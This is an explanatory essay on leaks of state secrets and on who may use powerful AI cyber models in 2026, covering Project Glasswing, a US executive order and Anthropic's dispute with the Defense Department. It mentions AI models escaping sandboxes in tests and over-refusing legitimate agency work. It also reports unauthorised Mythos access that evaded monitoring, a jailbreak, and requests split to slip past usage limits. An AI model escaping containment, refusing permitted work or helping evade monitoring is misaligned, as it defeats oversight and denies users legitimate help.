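Ultra offers a rough check. About 9,000 people worked for Bletchley Park at its peak, and the secret lasted for nearly 30 years after the war. At Grimes's lowest figure, the chance of a leak in that time would be about two in three, so the silence would have been lucky but unremarkable. If p were 0.1%, a leak would have been almost certain within a year. People who believed in the work and had nothing to expose were evidently far less likely to talk than 0.1% implies. This is another reason to doubt that one value of p fits every secret.

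### When a leak is the only check

Some people think a leak can be the only way to correct a secret program that has gone wrong. Their best example is the telephone records program. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. The officials who could have told them were bound to secrecy. Four months later the *Guardian* published a court order, leaked by Snowden, that required a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could sue.

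In December 2013 one federal judge found the telephone program probably unconstitutional, and 11 days later another upheld it. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorised it. In 2020 an appeals court in California also found it illegal, in the case of the San Diego taxi driver whom the program had arguably helped identify. The court upheld his conviction, but said the secret record did not support the impression officials had given of the program's value.

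The program had oversight before Snowden's leak, and Judge Walton had restricted it in 2009. But the surveillance court heard only the government's side, and it did not publish a full explanation of why it considered the program legal until September 2013, after the leak. Some members of Congress also knew about the program. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir", and added "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying so in public. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that the intelligence committees had failed to represent the public's concerns about surveillance.

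The House committee replied that Snowden could have complained to an inspector general or to Congress. He claimed to have raised his concerns with more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this. It also dated his bulk copying to July 2012, eight months before the Clapper testimony that Snowden later called his breaking point. These are fair reasons to doubt his account, but they don't show that a complaint would have worked, since the officials who would have received it had already approved the program or knew about it.

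A stronger objection is that Snowden took far more than he needed. The lawsuit over the telephone records depended mainly on one court order. The committee said the vast majority of his documents had nothing to do with Americans' privacy and instead described military and intelligence programs of interest to hostile governments. Someone who supports his decision to leak the order can still object to his taking the other documents.

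The damage Snowden did is harder to judge. The House Intelligence Committee reported that the leaks had lost the United States sources of intelligence that had saved American lives, and that repairs had already cost hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the committee's summary, a Defense Department review identified 13 high-risk issues, eight of which could put American troops at greater risk if Russia or China had the documents. Most of the supporting examples remain secret. The department had reviewed everything Snowden took to find the maximum possible damage, although the press had published or mentioned less than 0.1% of it. The intelligence agencies assessed only a small part of what he took. The government has a good case that the leak did serious harm, but outsiders can't check how much.

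Manning also said she wanted to inform the public, and the material she leaked included a video of an American helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed two Reuters journalists. Defense officials told the Senate in 2011 that the WikiLeaks releases had endangered people who had cooperated with the United States. The general who had led the military's review of the damage testified in 2013 that he knew of nobody killed because of the releases. The Army appeals court found that Manning had no First Amendment right to disclose the material, according to the Knight Institute's *Military Appellate Ct. Op., United States v. Manning* (2018). She received a 35-year sentence, and President Obama released her after about seven years.

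Teixeira's leak is very hard to defend as oversight. His lawyers said he had wanted to teach his friends about the war in Ukraine. The documents showed that the United States could warn Ukraine of coming Russian attacks, and some of them strained relations with South Korea and Israel, according to Task & Purpose. He pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

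## Who may use the strongest AI models: Claude Mythos and the approved lists of 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. Anthropic itself chose about 50 organisations that could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. By the end of June the US government was also approving users, after an order led Anthropic to cut off every customer of the newest version for two weeks. By December security teams could apply on a web page, but officials still helped Anthropic judge the most sensitive applications.

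### Why Anthropic held Mythos back

Most software contains flaws, and some of them let an intruder steal data or take over a machine. Finding these vulnerabilities and writing exploits to take advantage of them used to require rare expertise. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could do both better than all but the most skilled people, mostly without human guidance. It had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

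A programmer trying to repair OpenBSD and a criminal trying to crash it need much the same answer, so it is hard to write a query rule that helps only the programmer. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block Claude Mythos's most dangerous answers, so it limited who could use the model, hoping to give defenders a head start. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, expected other companies to release similar models within six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*.

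Anthropic called the restricted program Project Glasswing. Its 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

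This test favoured organisations whose code many others depend on. A small town's waterworks would not pass it, but would still benefit if the manufacturer of its pump controllers passed.

Some of the early choices were odd. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that CISA, the civilian agency that helps defend American government networks and infrastructure, was not on the first list, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model's capabilities. The NSA was using the model even though its overseer, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute with the company. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

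### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, restricted requests more than access to the model. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of 7 May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Security professionals who passed OpenAI's vetting could use the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group that defended critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse even less. OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at cybersecurity than GPT-5.5.

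The company illustrated the levels with a flaw that was already public. An ordinary user who asked for a working exploit got a refusal or an offer of something safer, such as a tool to check whether a system had the flawed software. A vetted user got the exploit and a test server to try it on. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted the user's request for a test against a live website.

That last request named a website without showing who owned it, and either an authorised tester or an attacker could have typed it. OpenAI therefore has to vet users beforehand and watch for misuse afterwards. It expected to widen access as it got better at confirming who its users were, what systems they were targeting and whether they had permission.

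Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement on 9 June, when it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved users. It described them as the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. If someone asked Fable a risky question about cybersecurity or biology, the system passed it to an older model. The company admitted that this would also affect some legitimate security work. Only a week earlier, it had written that no developer it knew of, itself included, had built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone.

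### Unapproved users on the first day

A handful of people in a private online forum began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly by using the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. They had been using the model regularly by the time Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed their access two weeks later.

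Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Bloomberg's source said the group also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but the company did not confirm this. The group reportedly avoided using Mythos for hacking to escape notice. This may well have worked, because monitoring for dangerous questions can miss an unapproved user who asks harmless ones.

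David Lindner, the security chief of a software company, was not surprised by the leak. He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that each addition to the list made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). The formula for leaks from an access list partly supports his view. If 50 organisations each gave 100 people access, and each person had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 99%.

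But under the same assumptions, the chance of a leak on any particular day, including the first, is only about 1.4%. That suggests the contractor's environment was much riskier than the average place on the list. The contractor also wasn't a partner, so inviting fewer companies to Project Glasswing would not have closed this route. Like the technicians who maintained the networks Snowden and Teixeira used, the contractor's staff had access because they supported the system.

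Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model if a random online forum did. China may have had it, but the forum's access is weak evidence of that, because the forum had an insider's help and a foreign intelligence service may not have had any.

### What the June order says

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

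The order requires agencies to develop a classified process for testing how capable AI models are at cyber tasks. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time. The agencies must also design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government use the model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access.

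Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", though news reports often describe them as coming before the public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 March 2027, the government can have it from 30 January. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can then use the model before everyone else.

The executive order also leaves out how to become a trusted partner. It states only that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Like most executive orders, it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company left off the list could not use it to challenge the decision.

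Two other provisions work against tight control. Under one, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or permit system for AI models. The other directs the Department of Homeland Security to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This second provision is meant to help people like the engineer at the invented waterworks.

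### The shutdown of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced that it was disabling both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Presumably it had no quick way to check every user's nationality. Security officers check each clearance applicant's citizenship before granting access, but Anthropic had already released Fable to the general public.

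The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said the government had offered only verbal evidence.

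That is only one side's account, and the government published no evidence for its own. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry believed the action had a factual basis. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, partly blamed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for alarming officials in April with his description of Mythos. Both remarks appear in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity* (2026).

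Sacks had a point, since officials who have heard that a model is too dangerous for the public will worry about a report that its safeguards have failed. Their worry was a reason to examine the jailbreak closely, but it did not explain why foreigners should lose access while Americans kept it. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but objected that this decision had not followed a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

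The shutdown also affected the NSA, whose director was supposed to decide which models the order covered. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some of the agency's analysts learned they would lose Mythos 5. Its red teams, staff who test the government's defences by trying to break in, would also lose access because their authority to use Mythos came through Project Glasswing. The agency may still have had access to earlier versions under other arrangements.

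Secrecy about the NSA's work had already caused a public misunderstanding. That month, Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours. After *The Economist* repeated the remark, its defence editor reported that an American official thought Warner had misunderstood. The model had taken part in an authorised test of internal networks. Few people outside the agency could have known enough about the test to correct him.

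### The government starts approving customers

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable. Returning the more dangerous version first makes sense only if the government trusted the approved users more than it trusted Fable's safeguards. By October, Anthropic was offering a later version, Fable 5.1, to the public.

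The same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to about 20 customers that the administration approved. OpenAI didn't name them. The company called the restriction temporary and said this kind of approval should not become "the long-term default". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, complained that political appointees were choosing companies one by one without any law or oversight.

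In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order had called for. Its published purpose was to collect reports of software flaws, rank them and coordinate repairs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Gold Eagle*). CNBC then reported that the administration was using the program to decide which organisations could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House replied that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

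The report relied on anonymous sources, but if it was right, the government had gone beyond the order. The order gives the clearinghouse no part in choosing users and describes the choice of partners as joint. A developer could still refuse in principle, but after the shutdown in June it would have had good reason to worry about the consequences.

The White House met AI companies on 4 August to go over the finished framework, and decided not to publish it. *Scoop* (2026), another Axios report, described some of its contents. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security storage, employees would have limited access, and detailed logs would record who used them. Officials from several parts of the government would join the review. The Ultra liaison units kept similar records of who had handled each decoded message. Such logs would also have made it easier to work out what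 Snowden took.

These rules deal with the government's own use of a model, and the rules for everyone else were still unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, where the threshold was or who the trusted partners were. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the meeting couldn't read the framework and that it was unclear whether a foreign government could become a partner.

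CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. By then, companies badly wanted to become trusted partners but were confused about how the program worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worried American officials most. But neither risk is a reason to keep a hospital from knowing where to apply.

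### How much a head start is worth

The best argument for restricting Mythos is that its users found many flaws before attackers had a similar tool. In about two months, the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical severity. Some participants later reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). That total doesn't separate serious flaws from minor ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the first. At the consulting firm Booz Allen, one analyst used the model to review eight systems in 12 days, which the firm said would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

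All of these figures come from Anthropic and its partners, and they are counts of flaws found rather than flaws fixed. By June, Anthropic said the slow part was now checking the flaws, reporting them and distributing fixes.

Suppose defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and can fix 1,000 a month. If attackers get a similar model after six months, 4,000 of the flaws will still be open. If it takes them a year, all 10,000 will be fixed with two months to spare. Doubling the rate of repair would clear the list in five months, so hiring more people to write and install patches could help as much as another half year of secrecy. Until the repairs are finished, attackers would also benefit from stealing the list of open flaws.

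The advantage also went to a small group at first. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had Mythos. That comparison understates the benefit, because a repair to Linux helps everyone who installs it, though it doesn't fix flaws in software that a hospital or bank wrote for itself.

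Restricting access was also good for business. Axios noted that the restrictions let Anthropic and OpenAI sell powerful models while keeping some control over them, and that security companies without access might be unable to match the products of those that had it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Anthropic may have had mixed motives, but the old flaws in OpenBSD and the video software were real, and the maintainers of both programs have repaired them.

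### RUSI's objections

Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, criticised these arrangements soon after the June shutdown. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, she accepts that there are good reasons to restrict the most capable models, but she worries that a few companies and officials decide who gets access, using criteria that others cannot see. She expects this to cause fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

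She uses "fragmentation" to mean that each company invents its own levels of access, with no shared rules or way to appeal. Some security researchers did not understand what kind of access they had received. Independent evaluators, who test whether models are safe, have a similar problem because nobody has agreed how much access they need. She contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which also lets officials demand access to models but sets out their powers in a published law.

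Exclusion is mainly a concern for other countries. The June directive showed that foreign users, including allies, could lose access to a model overnight. Hurel thinks this will push governments to build their own models or rely on ones that anyone can download, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Hurel is worried about the government controlling the companies, the reverse of the usual form of capture, in which an industry controls its regulator. If each company negotiates alone, officials can pressure them one at a time, and a company already labelled a supply-chain risk has little room to refuse. A close relationship with the government can also bring the companies contracts.

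To deal with these problems, she wants published criteria for reviewing a model and for choosing a trusted partner. She also wants limits from information security, such as need-to-know and time-limited access. She asks, for instance, whether a review needs 30 days or whether that was just the period everyone could agree on. She concedes that standards take a long time to write, and suggests starting with minimum rules on what to disclose.

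Events since June most strongly support her argument about capture. OpenAI objected to government approval in the same announcement in which it agreed to comply. The evidence on exclusion is more mixed. Anthropic was trying to include foreigners, having added partners in more than 15 countries only ten days before the directive, but the directive shows that a company's invitation gives them little assurance if the government can cancel it in an afternoon.

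### Applying for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic partly addressed the complaint about fragmentation on 6 October, when it opened its most capable models to security professionals at three levels of access (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Project Glasswing's members moved to the highest level. In November, the company released Mythos 5.2. It was better than earlier versions at finding vulnerabilities and, in controlled tests, less likely to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026).

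The rules for applicants in early December come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Most approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking suspected flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
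| Specialized Access | Authorised simulated attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applies with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company that wants Red Team Access for its own staff must prove that it has a serious security program, name the testing team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over each system approves every test in advance. It must also show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates. Only people on the named team may have access. If the company goes over its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it is back within the limit.

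The program also bars users at every level from asking for help with extortion, election interference or physical damage, among other things. Anthropic normally records what users do so that it can look for misuse, though some organisations are exempt.

When a security firm uses Mythos on a customer's behalf, the customer may receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but may not question the model or see its raw answers. The wartime rules on Ultra similarly let a general pass on an order based on a decoded message but not the message itself.

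The hypothetical waterworks would probably do better under these rules than under those in the first section. It could apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic recommends for most operators of critical infrastructure. The rules also allow coordinated disclosure, or reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it. The engineer could tell the manufacturer about the flaw in the pump controller, and the manufacturer could send a fix to the town downriver.

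Applicants still have little recourse if Anthropic turns them down, though they can apply again after seven days. Anthropic can also withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

The government's role is now most visible at the top level, where Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the US government". The rules mention no such review for the other two levels. If CNBC's account of July was correct, Anthropic seems to have regained much of its control over who can use Mythos once it is released. The government's list of trusted partners, by contrast, determines who can use a new model before release. In September it was still unclear how companies joined that list.

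On 30 November Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to approved American public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud, which US citizens operate. Approved customers can use the model there on material covered by American arms-export rules. Restricting who runs the computers lets the government keep sensitive work away from foreigners without closing the model to everyone else.

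## What government users may ask: AI models in defence and intelligence

The approved lists determine who may use a model, but in the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over what an approved user may do with it. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets on their own. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, replied that it would obey the law but not a supplier's extra rules. It eventually declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and the two sides were still in court in late November.

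### The models on government networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. That July it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI; the Anthropic agreement was for two years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that agencies used Claude to analyse intelligence, run simulations, and plan military and cyber operations.

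Some of the classified work ran through the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps commanders combine intelligence and choose targets. By September 2026 the department had moved Maven to other models, including newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Emil Michael, the department's head of research, said that about 90% of all its classified AI work had been moved off Claude and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

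For unclassified work, staff have GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and later added ChatGPT and Grok. One official told Vincent that staff could not submit work until they had run it through AI at least once. Another said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil users couldn't build agents or use the models inside their email. People who find the approved tool that slow may be tempted to use a private account for work, where the department has no record of what they ask.

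When an analyst asks Claude a question on a classified network, Anthropic can't read it. A monitor in Claude Gov gives each question a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Only the department and the contractors who run the system can check what analysts ask. Judge Rita Lin set out these undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

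### Two limits and a deadline

Claude's terms had always included the two limits, on surveillance and weapons, and for a long time the department didn't seem to mind them. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The argument began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude on GenAI.mil and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and it now agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but it kept these two.

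Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. An agency might lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about a person's movements and purchases. An analyst would once have needed weeks to turn them into a picture of that person's life, but a model could do the same for everyone in a city.

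The department thought military decisions belonged to the elected government, within limits set by Congress and the courts. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. A commander under missile attack would understandably not want to wait for a supplier to answer a call.

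Both rules contain a vague phrase that someone has to interpret. The department's own lawyers decide what is lawful under its rule, as the NSA's lawyers did when they approved the alert list for telephone records. Under Anthropic's rule, someone has to decide when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and the company has no electoral mandate to do so.

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how a company could be both a supply chain risk and essential to national security.

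Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47pm the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, though he expected the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

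### Two courts, two answers

Congress wrote the supply chain laws to guard against sabotage. One of them defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging a national security system, secretly adding functions to it or otherwise subverting it to spy on or disrupt it. Hegseth had relied on two such laws, and challenges under them go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that it couldn't, because a model doesn't change once the department or its contractor installs it, and Anthropic has no way to reach it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose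 workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin also pointed out that officials were still discussing how to use Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. But she agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference in an active war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered what the installed version of Claude might do, because the department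 would need a totally different one three months later.

On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Katsas raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

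Katsas had a point about future models. Any company's next model might refuse something unexpectedly, but Anthropic had said openly which uses it objected to, so the department had a particular reason to wonder what the company would train into later versions. Testing each version before installing it would catch many such refusals, though probably not the rare ones. The risk of such refusals is a good reason to buy from someone else or to keep a second supplier, as Michael said the department should have done anyway. It is a much weaker reason to tell contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military.

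Both rulings remained in effect in November. The department could exclude Claude from its own systems, but Lin had blocked the ban covering the rest of the government and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

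### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal bars using OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores for citizens, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. CDO Magazine reported that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract.

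On paper, this is one more limit than Anthropic wanted. But the contract also lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes", and the limit on weapons applies where law or policy already requires human control, according to SQ Magazine. The department writes much of that policy itself, so it could loosen the limit without asking OpenAI.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical controls. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that its models would run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field such as a drone. OpenAI would keep "full discretion" over its safety stack, the filters and other safeguards around the model, and its own security-cleared staff would stay "in the loop". It criticised other companies for relying mainly on usage policies. That fairly described Anthropic's position, since Lin's order calls the limits on Claude purely contractual.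 Amodei told his employees that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater".

The department complained that Anthropic might have too much technical control over its models. If OpenAI's account is right, the department then accepted a supplier with more. How much control OpenAI has depends largely on what the cleared staff do, since being in the loop could mean reading every suspicious question or attending a monthly meeting. OpenAI told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation and hoped other companies would get the same terms.

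Less is public about Google's terms. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to classified use for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly described the models as not intended for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no veto over lawful operations, and Google was to help adjust its safety filters if the government asked. The language about intended use may be useful in a later dispute, but it doesn't prevent users from asking the models about those uses.

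### Enforcing a limit on a secret network

Suppose an official wants to use an AI model to identify everyone who attended a protest, which the company's contract forbids. The company could train the model to refuse. This works even when the company can't see the request, and it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a violation. But the model often can't tell why someone is asking. The official could have it match telephone numbers to locations on Monday and to names on Tuesday, and each request might look like part of a search for a kidnapped soldier.

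Trained refusals also stop legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Even a low error rate produces many wrong refusals on a busy network. If staff ask a million questions a day and 100 of them are forbidden, a model that refuses 95% of the forbidden questions and 0.5% of the others would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse about 5,000. About 98% of its refusals would be mistakes, and staff would soon ask for a different model.

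The customer can instead keep logs and review them. Reviewers can compare questions an official asked on different days and ask for an explanation. If their suspicion is mistaken, the result is an awkward conversation rather than a failed operation. The Claude Gov risk scores could help them decide where to look. But a department that reviews its own logs will catch an employee who breaks its rules much more readily than a practice its leaders have approved. It can also miss whatever it doesn't count as a use of the model, as the FBI did with its filtering tool. A complete record of what intelligence officers ask would show a foreign spy what the United States doesn't know, so the logs need as much protection as the answers.

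Outside inspectors, such as an inspector general, a court or cleared auditors working for Congress, have less reason to excuse the department, but they arrive late and see only part of the record. If they read 1,000 of the million questions at random, their chance of finding at least one of the 100 forbidden ones is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. They would do better to read the questions with the highest risk scores, if the scores are reliable and the department hands them over. An agency can also mislead its inspectors unintentionally, as the NSA did with the surveillance court.

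Each of these methods can catch some misuse that the others miss. Refusals suit the few uses that are wrong whatever the reason, logs suit uses that are right or wrong depending on the reason, and only inspectors are likely to challenge the customer's leaders. As far as the public record shows, no outside inspectors of this kind checked compliance with Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov. The company was therefore fighting for a rule, but probably would not have known if the rule was broken. The rule could still have mattered, because an official who knows that a contract forbids something may refuse to do it or report it, and the customer would find it awkward to explain away a signed promise if the practice became public.

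### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The government also wants some control over how models answer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

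The order's stated purpose is to give the government reliable answers, and its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Google's Gemini produced such pictures in 2024, and Google apologised. An analyst could hardly object to the order's first principle, which resembles the standards that human analysts have followed since the Iraq failure.

Critics mainly object to who decides whether a model is neutral. The order calls diversity, equity and inclusion a "destructive" ideology but names no comparable dogma on the right. Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, warned that companies would have a financial incentive to keep their chatbots from upsetting the administration. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that companies might abandon work on reducing real biases, which would make their models less accurate.

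The enforcement terms are fairly mild. A company can comply by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. If it breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can cancel the contract and charge it for the cost of removing the model. The order also allows exceptions for national security systems, but Hegseth's January memorandum told the department to avoid models with ideological "tuning" and to make objectivity a main criterion for buying models.

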